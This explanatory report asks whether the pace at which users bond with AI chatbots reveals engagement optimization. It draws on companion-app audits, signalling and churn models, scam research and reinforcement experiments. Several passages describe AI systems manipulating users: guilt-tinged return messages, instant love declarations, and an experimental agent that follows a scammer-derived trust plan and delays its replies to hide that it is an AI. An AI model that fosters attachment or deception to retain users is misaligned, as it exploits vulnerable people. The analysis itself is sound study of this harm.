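# Can the Pace of Growing Attachment Show That an AI Is Optimizing for Engagement?

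## The question, its terms and the three answers

Some people who regularly talk to an AI chatbot grow attached to it. They miss it, rely on it, and in some cases call it a friend or a spouse. Many of them use companion apps such as Replika, which mainly offer an ongoing relationship with an AI character. Others use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which people mostly use for writing, coding and everyday questions. Companies often earn more when people keep using a product, so it is natural to wonder whether someone engineered the attachment to keep users coming back. People on both sides sometimes cite how long the attachment took to form as evidence.

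Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* includes an account of an attachment that grew slowly, told by a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts under the pseudonym Vera. She began using AI in 2023 for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025 she and "Theodore", a customized version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she said, "it just kind of happened." Theodore has no memory between conversations, so Vera uploads summaries of the relationship each time they talk.

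Suppose an outsider knows only that her conversations with the system took about two years to go from dog food to love, and that she put in a good deal of effort. Should the outsider think it less likely, more likely or about as likely as before that anyone tuned the system to keep her talking?

### What the words mean

Attachment here means a user's felt bond with an AI, which researchers can measure by sadness at parting, reliance and the wish to return, among other things. Psychologists often use the word more strictly, following attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their caregivers. In that theory, a person attached to someone tries to stay close to them, suffers at separation, turns to them for comfort (a "safe haven") and draws from them the confidence to go and do other things (a "secure base"). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas,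 2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four signs, though it grants that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors are more sceptical. They reviewed 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots and found that the studies fall short of showing true attachment, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). This report uses the looser sense, which leaves that dispute open, because a question about pace requires only a bond that can grow.

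Engagement is measured use, such as messages sent, session length and days active. It can be high where attachment is low. In a US-UK survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli, covered in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. Companies, though, see how much people use a system, not how attached they feel. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) cites research on the way many systems treat time or activity as a signal of success.

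Retention is the share of users who keep using a product over a given period, and churn is the share who leave. Harper Zhu's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed* gives company figures for Bside, a game in which players create and raise an AI character. About 60% of new players came back the next day and about 25% a week later, compared with mobile benchmarks of roughly 26% and 11 to 13%. Yet 41% of active players in July 2026 never opened the chat. So people can keep using a product without talking to it much or loving it.

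Pace is how attachment changes over time, as distinct from its level. It includes both the slope and the shape of the curve. Two users might both end the year at a level of 6 on a 7-point scale of closeness, although one got there in a week and stayed while the other climbed a little every month. Real users' curves are harder to interpret because chatbot makers replaced their models several times between 2023 and 2025, so a bond that grew over those years may have grown with a series of different products.

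### Where optimization can happen

Engagement optimization means training, selecting or designing a system to increase measured use, whether or not users benefit. A company can do this in one part of its work and not in others, which is one reason arguments about it repeat without being resolved.

An AI can come to optimize for engagement through its training objective. A company records which replies kept users talking and which ended the conversation. It trains a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, to predict that outcome, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. After enough rounds, the chatbot produces the kind of reply that people answer. Engagement was an explicit design goal before today's large language models. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes XiaoIce, an earlier social chatbot, as having an architecture "optimized for sustained engagement".

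A company can also optimize by choosing among finished models. Say it trains five versions without considering engagement, gives each to a random group of users, and releases the version whose group returned most often. This is an A/B test with five arms instead of two. The company has optimized for return visits, even though an engineer on the training team could truthfully say that nothing in the training objective rewarded them. If the company does this at every release, the effect can build up.

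Product features can also raise use without any change to the model. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited five popular companion apps. Three of them gave users in-app currency for the first visit of each day. All five nudged people to return regularly, for example through unprompted notifications or messages expressing worry after an absence.

Use can also rise when nobody aimed for it. A developer might train a chatbot on user approval, favouring the replies that people rated highly. People tend to like warmth and agreement, so the trained model supplies more of both, and users come back for it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls attachment "a predictable consequence" of optimizing for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement. The prediction still looks sound if continued engagement is removed from that list. Ryan Boyd, a computational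 social scientist at the University of Texas, made a similar point to Science Focus, saying that chatbots have learned to speak in a way humans like, though Boyd hesitated to call this hijacking.

This by-product is not engagement optimization under the definition above, because use was never the target. The user may feel no difference, but the difference matters for judging the company and wherever a law refers to purpose. The place to look for the company's training methods is its own documents.

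### Three answers

One answer is that attachment is less likely to have been engineered if it grew slowly. The best argument for this rests on how quickly apps lose users. If Zhu's benchmarks are roughly right, only about one newcomer in eight is back a week after installing a typical mobile app, so a company that wants to keep people has a strong reason to make them feel something on the first evening. Some companion apps seem to do this. One critic of the industry told Scientific American that two minutes after downloading an app, they received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" In the audit by Rauh and colleagues, characters claimed a connection with the user very soon after the first exchange. By comparison, a bond that emerged over two years from calculations about dog food seems to have grown by itself.

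Users' own histories fit this picture. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with companions on general-purpose chatbots. None had set out to form a romance; they had come for help with job applications, work problems or writing, or for role-play. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. They put relationships that began unintentionally, out of practical use, at 10.2%, and those that people had deliberately sought at 6.5%. (Most posts evidently fit neither label.)

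Neither team argues that nobody engineered a bond just because it was slow and unplanned. That inference seems to be common but to have no published defender, and it is the weak step, since a user's lack of intention is not evidence about the designer's intentions. An unplanned romance also doesn't always start with the user. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults about romances with AI, including a 23-year-old who used Claude and Gemini. Her chatbot finished an essay with thanks to "my human partner", and when she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing. She may have drifted into the relationship, but the chatbot proposed it, so "it just happened" is a poor description of the chatbot's part. This falls well short of showing that Anthropic or Google trained for such behavior.

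The opposite answer takes slow, effortful growth as a sign of skilled retention design. Whether it is one depends largely on the horizon, the length of time over which an optimizer counts results. An optimizer that counts only the next reply gains nothing by holding affection back, but one that counts results over a year can. A character that offers total devotion on the first night leaves the user little to come back for, and a user who has spent months building a relationship has more to lose by leaving.

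Designers do give each other this advice. MegaNova's *Why Most AI Characters Get Boring After 10 Chats*, a vendor's blog post, recommends an "attachment curve" in five stages, starting from controlled distance, and warns against characters that give everything immediately. WaifuStack's *building an affection system for ai characters* describes a developer's system that starts characters as strangers and scores trust, affection and three other dimensions from 1 to 10, so whether they warm up depends on how the user treats them. *Relationship Management System* proposes software that would match a chatbot's tone and depth to the current stage of a relationship and flag trouble before the user withdraws.

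Among named writers, Zhu comes closest to holding this view. Zhu calls the player's first session in Bside, spent building a character, "the down payment that every later return protects". The claim is about effort, not slowness as such. In Zhu's data, players were 5.4 percentage points more likely to return seven days after a day of "adventures" with their character than after a day of chat, and the gap held in all 24 daily groups old enough to check. But these are correlations, as Zhu says, and adventures attract players who were already invested.

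So a designer can build slowness in on purpose. But a vendor's advice isn't evidence that the method works, let alone that slow bonds usually form that way. For slow growth to point towards engineering, it would have to be rarer where nobody was optimizing, and human friendships commonly take time and work without a retention team. Vera's case also fits this answer poorly. Much of her effort goes into making up for a missing memory, and it would be strange for a team intent on keeping her to leave that unfixed.

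The remaining answer is that pace alone is almost no evidence either way, because too many different causes produce the same growth curve. The same cause can also produce different curves. In Replika, Linky and Paradot, three of the apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues, characters profess closeness from the start, and relationship levels unlock further "intimacy" as the user does more. Someone who became attached because of the opening declarations and someone who became attached while working up through the levels would show very different growth, even though the same engineered product caused both.

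Bonds can also develop without a company trying to keep a customer. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic research chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their ratings of the chatbot began to converge on the ratings they had given their own companions. Participants who liked the chatbot less were more likely to drop out, which probably made the convergence look stronger, and all participants already had habits from an existing companion. Even so, the researchers had added no features meant to make the chatbot lovable.

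Hwang and colleagues recommend that designers slow the early stages of a relationship, through limited responsiveness and measured disclosure, to protect users from attaching too fast. They don't argue that pace is uninformative, but their recommendation may be the best argument for that answer. A cautious developer and a patient, exploitative one could both have reason to release a chatbot that warms up slowly, and the growth curve would not show which of them had made it.

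### Putting a number on it

All three answers are claims about a single quantity, the likelihood ratio. It is how much more probable an observation is if the system optimizes for engagement than if it does not:

likelihood ratio = P(slow growth, if the system optimizes) ÷ P(slow growth, if it does not)

Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a given chatbot optimizes for engagement, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 60% of attached users of optimizing systems bonded slowly, and 20% of attached users of other systems did (both figures are invented). The ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so learning that an attached user of this chatbot bonded slowly raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If both figures were 40%, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at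 50%.

On this scale, people who think slowness counts against engineering claim a ratio below 1. A ratio of one third, for example, would lower the outsider's estimate from 50% to 25%. People who see slowness as skilled design claim a ratio above 1, and those who think pace is uninformative put it close to 1.

The first two groups could each be right about some companies while the third is right overall. For example, half of all optimizing systems might work on a short horizon and rush the user, so that only 10% of their attached users bonded slowly, while the other half work on a long horizon and the figure is 70%. With equal numbers of attached users in each half, the average is 40%. If slow bonding is also 40% among attached users of systems that don't optimize, the ratio is 1. An outsider then can't learn anything from the curve, though someone who already knew which sort of company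 they were dealing with could.

The denominator of the fraction needs as much care as the numerator. "Does not optimize for engagement" covers both a drab tool that nobody tried to make pleasant and a warm chatbot trained on user approval. A finding might be three times as probable with an AI that optimizes for engagement as with the drab tool, but hardly more probable than with the warm chatbot. Anyone who compares only against the drab tool will be far too confident that the AI is optimizing for engagement.

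The evidence comes from theory, learning experiments, habit studies, chatbot trials, users' accounts, developers' documents and app audits. For each kind, we ask what likelihood ratio it supports and against which alternative.

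## What theory predicts about slow and fast bonding

People have long taken a slow courtship as a sign of sincerity, because a suitor who wanted a quick gain would probably have given up before completing a year of weekly calls. Biologists and economists have modeled this intuition and identified the conditions under which slowness is evidence of sincerity. Many of those conditions don't hold when the suitor is a chatbot.

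### Why a long courtship can be honest

In an invented example, a man courts a woman who can't tell whether he is sincere. A sincere man would get 40 units of benefit from the relationship, and an exploiter would get 10, since he leaves once he has what he came for. Either man loses 2 units a week to courting, in time, money and missed chances. If she makes him wait w weeks, an exploiter nets 10 − 2w, which is negative after week 5, while a sincere man nets 40 − 2w, which stays positive until week 20. Any wait between 5 and 20 weeks is therefore worthwhile only for a sincere man, so she can tell the two apart even if she is a poor judge of character.

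In *Duration of courtship effort as a costly signal*, Seymour and Sozou (2009) modelled courtship with no announced deadline. Both sides give something up for each day it lasts, and it ends when one of them quits or the female accepts. Suitable males persist, while unsuitable ones drop out at random times. The random timing matters because if all the unsuitable males gave up on day 10, a female could safely accept anyone still there on day 11, and an unsuitable male would then benefit from staying one more day.

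So the female never becomes certain, but the longer a suitor stays, the more likely he is to be suitable. Suppose half of all suitors are unsuitable and a tenth of the remaining unsuitable ones leave each week (these numbers are also invented). After 20 weeks, about 12% of the unsuitable suitors are left, so a suitor who is still there has an 89% chance of being suitable. A suitable male is about eight times as likely as an unsuitable one to last 20 weeks.

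Robert Seymour cautioned in a column by Sally Law for Live Science that the model "is very simple" and leaves out language, memory and social environment. A person's bond with a chatbot consists almost entirely of these.

A slow, demanding courtship proves little unless it would be a bad deal for an exploiter in particular. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) make a similar point about animal signals in *A general signalling theory*. They re-examined the models that biologists usually cite in support of the handicap principle, Amotz Zahavi's 1975 proposal that a signal such as a peacock's train is believable because it is wasteful. They argue that the principle is wrong, because signals in those models are honest only when a low-quality animal that exaggerated would lose more than it gained. Honest animals may give up nothing. The courtship example fits this reading, because both men give up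 the same 2 units a week, and the wait separates them only because they stand to gain different amounts.

Longer courtship isn't always better, even among animals. Cressman and Křivan (2020), in *Reducing courtship time promotes marital bliss*, revisited a game that Richard Dawkins described in 1976. Males are faithful or philandering, and females are "coy", meaning they insist on courtship, or "fast". In Dawkins's version, offspring are worth 15 points to each parent, raising them takes away 20 points in total, and courtship takes away 3 from each partner. The population balances when five eighths of males are faithful and five sixths of females are coy. Cressman and Křivan measured the losses as time instead. As they shortened the courtship, almost any starting population ended up with mostly faithful males, presumably because insisting on a short courtship takes little time.

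This result is compatible with Seymour and Sozou's because the two models differ in how exploiters behave. Philanderers in this game are assumed to refuse all courtship, so a brief courtship keeps them out as well as a long one would. Seymour and Sozou's unsuitable males will court for a while. The necessary length of a test therefore depends on how much courtship an exploiter will tolerate.

### Starting small

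Economists developed a related idea by studying business partnerships. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Joel Watson (1999) modelled two partners who each don't know whether the other is trustworthy. Together they set the stakes of the relationship, starting low and raising them over time, and either can betray the other at any point. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, Rauch and Watson (1999) applied the idea to firms that try out a new supplier in a developing country with a trial order or a pilot project. Rauch and Watson linked starting small to the risk involved, the cost of searching for another partner and the expected life of a successful partnership.

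Raising the stakes slowly can expose a cheat early. Suppose betrayal pays whatever is at stake that week, and an impatient cheat values next week's money at 80% of this week's. If the stakes grow by 10% a week, waiting turns 100 into 110, which is worth only 88 to him today, so he betrays his partner at once, while there is little to steal. If the stakes grow by 50% a week, waiting is worth 120, so he cooperates for as long as that growth lasts. The stakes must grow by less than 25% a week to expose him early, and more slowly still to expose a more patient cheat.

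In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, the most efficient arrangements separate good partners from bad ones quickly, and good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. Trust rises slowly, but partners learn most about each other early, from chances to betray that they didn't take. Two years of friendship are therefore little evidence of trustworthiness if the friend never had a chance to cheat.

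The scheme doesn't work against a patient cheat. A company that borrows at 10% a year discounts next week's money by about 0.2%. If it were the cheat in this example, it would gain by waiting to cheat as long as the stakes grew at almost any rate.

### Exploiters at both speeds

Human manipulators work at different speeds. Some move fast by "love bombing", which means showering a new partner with attention, gifts and declarations of love within days or weeks, often to gain control over them. This fits the courtship models, which predict that exploiters should rush if they lose a lot by waiting.

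Romance scammers mostly work slowly. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024) drew on victims' online accounts ("pig butchering" refers to fattening up a victim before taking the money). Romance scams involved 4 weeks to 6 months of grooming, and those that led to a fake investment took 2 to 4 months. Scams with fake celebrities lasted hours or days, but only because the victims saw through them. The longest scams lasted several months to a year, and in these the scammer took money repeatedly and so had no reason to end the relationship.

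Waiting doesn't screen out scammers because a week of courtship costs a syndicate little compared with what it stands to gain. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people from inside scam operations, most of them low-level workers and many of them trafficked. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. A single worker may keep dozens of conversations going, and losses often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per victim. Courtship still costs something, so scammers use the delay to screen their targets, dropping those who have little money, reply rarely, keep doubting or fail to warm up.

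Scammers also imitate starting small. According to *Love as Bait*, a review of research on romance scams, the first request for money is often small, such as help with a plane ticket. Gressel and colleagues' informants described fake investment platforms that let victims make small early withdrawals of real money. A victim who reasons like one of Watson's partners will raise the stakes because the small ones went well, which is what the scammer wants.

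In the scams described in the same review, compliments and romantic declarations come early, but the request for money may come months or even years later. The relationship can therefore be called fast or slow, depending on whether one times the declarations or the request. Anyone who cites the pace of a bond with an AI likewise needs to specify which part of it they timed.

### What changes when the suitor is a program

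If each week of waiting in the invented courtship took away 0.01 units instead of 2, the exploiter, who still stands to gain 10, could wait 1,000 weeks (more than 19 years) before he lost by it. A woman who wanted to outlast him would have to wait even longer.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI access. But the expense of AI comes from producing messages, and a reserved message costs about as much to produce as a gushing one.

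A more basic difference is when the exploiter benefits. In the courtship models he benefits at the end, so every extra week is a loss to him, and that loss makes slowness a sign of honesty. A company that earns money from use benefits from every message along the way, so a slower build-up brings it more income. With a flat monthly fee, the company may prefer that a subscriber write less, but it still earns money for every month the subscriber stays.

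Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how freely a developer can set the pace of bonding. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent. Both partners followed a day-by-day plan for building platonic trust, which the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. The volunteers trusted the AI more (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive". On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the humans.

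The comparison has weaknesses. The human partners had six hours of training, they recommended a different app from the AI's, and 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. For the question of pace, though, the design matters more than the scores. The researchers set the pace in advance by giving trust-building a week, and the agent followed that plan. They also had it wait a few minutes before replying, since instant answers would have revealed that it was an AI.

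A slow program does risk losing users, since most newcomers leave an app within a week. That loss matters to a developer optimizing for engagement but not to one who doesn't care about use, so slowness involves a real trade-off by Számadó and colleagues' standard. Slow growth therefore still suggests that attachment to software wasn't engineered, but only because of this risk. How strongly it suggests this depends on whether slowness later makes up for the lost users.

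### Slow compared with what?

Ordinary friendship also develops slowly. The classic account is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. In this theory, people become close by disclosing things about themselves, starting with safe topics and moving to private ones, and they continue as long as the rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Altman and Taylor expected people to move quickly through the safe topics and more slowly as the topics became more private.

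In 2018, the communication researcher Jeffrey Hall estimated how many hours friendships take to form by surveying adults who had recently moved house and following new university students for nine weeks. His estimates were roughly 50 hours together for an acquaintance to become a casual friend, 90 to become a friend and more than 200 to become a close friend. A chatbot that warms up over months therefore does so at an ordinary human pace. The denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that pace if the AI isn't optimizing for engagement, has to account for this.

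Hall's use of hours also shows a problem with measuring pace in weeks. Two hundred hours at 15 minutes a day take 800 days, more than two years. At three hours a day they take 67 days. Hall studied only people, but if bonds with chatbots also depend on hours, two users of the same chatbot could bond at very different rates per week because one has more free time. An optimizer that drew people into longer sessions would make bonding take fewer weeks, even if each hour of conversation had no more effect than before. Slow growth in weeks is therefore evidence against optimization, but probably very weak evidence, because jobs, sleep and loneliness must change people's hours far more than most design choices do.

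### Hook or investment

A toy model illustrates the trade-off between quick and slow warmth. Each week, a system can use either a "hook" or an "investment" with a user. A hook, such as a sudden declaration of love or a cliffhanger, yields 10 units of use that week and nothing afterwards. An investment, such as patiently getting to know the user's family and work, yields 6 units that week and adds 0.5 units the next week, an amount that then shrinks by 10% each week.

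The investment gives up 4 units now. Over the following n weeks it brings back

0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which comes to 3.97 after 15 weeks and 4.07 after 16. So the investment wins only if more than 15 later weeks count. An optimizer with a shorter horizon picks the hook every time. If a company chooses between versions by a seven-day test, the investment scores at most 6.5 against 10, even though it would have won in the long run.

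Users also leave. If 5% leave every week, the company has to multiply the gain in the first later week by 0.95, in the second by 0.95², and so on. The total over all later weeks is then 0.475 ÷ 0.145, or about 3.3. This is less than 4, so the investment isn't worthwhile, however patient the company is. It would break even if about 2.4% of users left each week.

| Weekly churn | Users left after a year | Later use gained, with no time limit | Later weeks that must count for investment to win |
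|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5.0 | 16 |
| 1% | 59% | 4.5 | 19 |
| 2% | 35% | 4.2 | 27 |
| 5% | 7% | 3.3 | never |

The numbers are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. High churn and a short horizon both favour producing the strongest feelings first, so a user of such a system would probably bond early or not at all. With low churn and a long horizon, attachment can build slowly.

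Real churn isn't constant either. It is usually highest among newcomers and falls among those who stay, so a company with a long horizon might do best to build attachment quickly in the first week, then focus on the users who remain. Attachment would grow fast at first, then gradually over a long period. Replika, Linky and Paradot, with their early declarations and relationship levels, look rather like this from outside. That doesn't prove that anyone calculated the best pace, since a designer could produce the same design by copying other games.

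The model does not account for investment making users less likely to leave, which is what retention designers promise. Suppose a user brings in 10 units every week they stay, and one week of investment permanently lowers their weekly chance of leaving from 5% to 4.5%. Even without counting any other later gains, the company recovers the 4 lost units by the 16th week, and everything after that is profit. So a small effect on churn can make the slow strategy worthwhile where the original calculation ruled it out. A company that looked only one week ahead would reject the strategy because it would see a gain of just 0.05 units.

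Slow growth is therefore evidence that a system wasn't tuned for engagement over days, but hardly evidence that it wasn't tuned for engagement over a year. The vendors who recommend a slow "attachment curve" expect that holding back warmth will reduce churn, and we can't tell from theory whether they are right.

### One curve, many objectives

Even complete logs of who used a chatbot, when and for how long might not reveal what the company was aiming at, and they contain far more information than one user's growth curve. Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover an agent's goals from its behaviour, has a well-known problem here because many goals fit the same behaviour. Work on online platforms shows how serious this problem can be.

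Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or they may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their model each user has an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a reflective side, which would like to leave after getting what it came for. The platform sees only how long people stay:

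expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that the user still truly wants more, and p is the chance that an item grips the user's impulsive side. An item is worth v to a user who still wants it, and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, a user wants five items, takes five and gets a benefit of 10. If the company then makes a change and the average session grows to nine items, it can't tell from the session logs which of two things happened. The product may have improved so that people want nine items (q = 8/9), which raises the benefit to 18. Or it may have become harder to put down (p = 0.8), so that people still want five but sit through four more, which lowers the benefit to 6.

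If the company keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until the benefit reaches zero at 15 items. Beyond that length, the reflective side stops opening the app at all, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". This looks baffling to the company, because use climbed steadily until the user quit. A user whose use has been rising for a long time may therefore still be about to quit.

The platform in this model isn't greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that its owners want only to make users happy and rely on session length because they can't observe happiness. A greedy owner who watched the same number would make the same choices. So usage data can hide the motive as well as the effect on the user. (By the definition used here both owners are optimizing for engagement, whatever they tell themselves.)

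In the model, users' tastes stay fixed, but attachment is a change in the user. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this gap and mention that later work could add habit formation. Adding it would hardly make the logs easier to interpret, because a growing bond is another reason sessions might lengthen.

They do suggest using evidence from outside the session logs, such as satisfaction surveys and the number of people who show up at all, and inserting a break into sessions. Someone who still wants to talk will continue after the break, while someone who was only hooked gets a chance to leave, so it is a bad sign if many people leave right after it.

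A chatbot's offer of a break, on the other hand, is little evidence of its developer's motives. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) treats breaks as a way to increase long-term engagement. In its model, people come back more often when what they get outweighs a natural decay in their interest, and less often when it doesn't. With that rule alone, a good enough recommender would increase use without limit, which is unrealistic, so the model also makes interest fall with extended use. A company that measures use over a whole year then has a selfish reason to suggest breaks. A chatbot may suggest continuing the conversation tomorrow because its developer worries about dependence, or because its developer has noticed that tired users quit.

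*Engagement Maximization* (2022), by the economists Benjamin Hébert and Weijie Zhong, models a platform that maximizes engagement. A user has a decision to make, and the platform controls the information that reaches them. The user can leave at any time, and the platform profits from all the attention they give it. In a simplified version, suppose a user would spend up to 30 minutes to learn the right answer to a question. A helpful platform gives the answer at once. An engagement-maximizing platform gives it at a random moment, with an average wait of 30 minutes. However long the user has already waited, the expected remaining wait is still 30 minutes, so leaving never looks better than staying. On average, the wait uses up everything the answer was worth, and the user ends up no better off than without the platform. The paper's main model, in which people can take in information only at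 a limited rate, gives the same result.

In the stripped-down version, each user learns nothing for a while and then everything at once, but averaging over thousands of users hides these jumps. About 63% have their answer after half an hour and 86% after an hour, so the average rises smoothly and gradually levels off, even though no individual learns that way. Similarly, a study that plots a group's average closeness week by week may show a gentle rise even if every participant bonded in a single evening, a different evening for each.

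Even within this one model, the platform's objective doesn't determine the pace. Hébert and Zhong note that there are generally many optimal policies, so the platform can lead the user's beliefs along different paths and get the same engagement. They also prove a result that bears closely on slow bonds, although their subject is information, not affection. If the platform can change people's minds only gradually, and the question has only two possible answers, the policy that is best for the user also maximizes engagement. A platform that aims to benefit the user could therefore behave identically throughout to one that aims to maximize engagement.

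With three or more possible answers, the two can differ, because the selfish platform can then keep people busy with information that has no bearing on their choice. The speed at which people learned would not be enough to reveal this, so an observer would have to look at what the platform was telling them.

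## Laboratory experiments on reinforcement schedules and effort

Vendors who advise designers to hold back a character's warmth expect this to make users stay longer. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea since the 1930s by rewarding an action either every time or only some of the time, then stopping the reward and seeing how long the action continues.

### Schedules of reward

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which actions earn a reward. Continuous reinforcement rewards every action, as when a vending machine drops a can each time someone pays, while partial reinforcement rewards only some. A café that gives away every tenth coffee uses a fixed-ratio schedule. A variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after a number of actions that varies around a set average, so the next reward could always be one action away. Slot machines use a close relative, the random-ratio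 schedule, in which every play has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results. Other schedules depend on time, as when the post comes once a day and checking the letterbox ten times earns nothing extra.

Extinction is the fading of a learned action after its reward stops. People and animals usually need more attempts to learn an action when only some attempts are rewarded, but they keep doing it longer once the rewards stop. Psychologists call this seemingly paradoxical persistence the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

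De Meyer, Beckers and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*, tested the effect on 111 children aged 8 to 12, 49 of whom had ADHD. Ten coloured balls appeared on a touchscreen, and each child had to find the correct colour by pressing. Some children got a sweet and a thumbs-up for every correct press, and others for about one correct press in five, at unpredictable points. For the remaining children, the researchers began by rewarding every correct press and gradually thinned the rewards to one in five. After 20 sweets the rewards stopped without warning, and the children could go on pressing for two minutes. Children with and without ADHD performed much alike, so these averages combine them:

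| Reward for correct presses | Presses needed to earn 20 sweets | Presses on the correct colour after rewards stopped | All presses after rewards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 81 | 7 | 53 |
| Every time at first, thinning to one in five | 196 | 19 | 59 |
| One in five throughout | 364 | 20 | 73 |

Children who had earned a sweet every time soon went back to something like guessing. Only 13% of their later presses were on the colour that used to earn a sweet, compared with the 10% expected from random pressing.

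The difference in learning speed is smaller than the table suggests. Earning 20 sweets takes about 100 correct presses when one in five is rewarded, compared with 20 when every one is. Roughly a quarter of all presses were correct under both schedules, so most of the extra presses came from the lower rate of reward. The one-in-five schedule also gave the children about five times as much practice at pressing the correct colour before the sweets stopped, which may explain some of their persistence. De Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that any study comparing continuous with partial reward has this problem.

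Adults gambling for money behave similarly. In *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, James, O’Malley and Tunney (2016) had 122 people play a simulated slot machine that paid out on either 70% or 30% of plays. A bet was 3p, the average win was 20p, and players could skip any turn. Once they had won £10, they got 50 more turns on which nobody could win. While the machine still paid, the 70% group bet somewhat more often than the 30% group. After the wins stopped, the 70% group bet far less. The researchers estimated by regression that it placed a little under half as many bets as the 30% group when turns were 3 seconds apart, and about a quarter as many when turns were 10 seconds apart.

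Two details probably inflate that gap. James and colleagues excluded three people who played the lean, slow machine and quit almost as soon as they reached £10, which raised the group's average. Players on the lean machine also needed roughly three times as many bets to win £10, so they had more practice. Still, the difference is large, and these details are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why unreliable rewards leave lasting behaviour

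One explanation is that people fail to notice that the reward has stopped. Someone used to winning 70% of the time would lose three plays in a row less than 3% of the time, so three straight losses are a strong hint that something has changed. Someone used to winning 30% of the time would need ten straight losses to get an equally strong hint. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a simulated learner that judged its situation by the time since its last reward. It also showed the partial reinforcement effect, even though it had no feelings.

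Other explanations give disappointment a role. In Abram Amsel's frustration theory, someone who has often been let down and then rewarded learns to keep going while frustrated. In E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory, the memory of recent failures becomes a cue that a reward is coming. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 review, treats both theories as well established and says findings about dopamine are compatible with them. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb likewise concluded in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* that the effect comes from what animals learn on unrewarded attempts, not from a lower rate of reward as such. But frustration can't fully explain the effect. According to *Avian Emotions*, when attempts follow each other closely, a short-term memory of the last outcome can produce it without any emotion.

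The explanations lead to different predictions about a chatbot user. Suppose a companion's replies have become dull. If the user stays because they haven't noticed the change, telling them plainly that the old version is gone should make them leave quickly. If they have learned to expect a good reply after a run of dull ones, telling them may have little effect.

De Meyer and colleagues describe the evidence for the effect as less clear-cut in humans than in animals. When the same person experiences both schedules, the effect often shrinks, and sometimes the reliably rewarded behaviour lasts longer. Field studies of paid work have mostly found that partial reward lowers total output, because people do less while the schedule is running and their later persistence doesn't make up for it.

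The loss tends to be greatest when people have something better to do. A chatbot that was charming only some of the time would therefore risk losing users who have friends or could switch to a rival's app. It would lose fewer of the users who have no attractive alternative, and a bad attachment would presumably harm those users most.

### Starting generously

Animal trainers avoid the slow start by rewarding every success at first and thinning out the rewards later. A puppy gets a treat each time it sits, then every second time, then only occasionally. In De Meyer and colleagues' experiment, this approach had most of the advantages of both schedules. Children whose rewards were thinned out needed little more than half as many presses to earn their 20 sweets as children rewarded one time in five throughout, and they persisted just as long.

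If rewards are gradually thinned, the behaviour should rise steeply while they are plentiful, then hold up as each one takes more and more work to earn. A designer who followed the laboratory evidence would therefore make a character delightful on the first evening and less often afterwards. A character that is distant from the start resembles the one-in-five schedule, which took longer and produced no extra persistence. So far as these experiments bear on pace, they are slight evidence against the idea that a slow start is a sign of skilled design.

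The experiments measured presses, though, not fondness. If attachment depends on accumulated hours, thinning the reinforcement schedule could make a person's use rise quickly while their attachment rose more slowly. An observer would then reach opposite conclusions about pace depending on whether they tracked messages or feelings.

### Working for it

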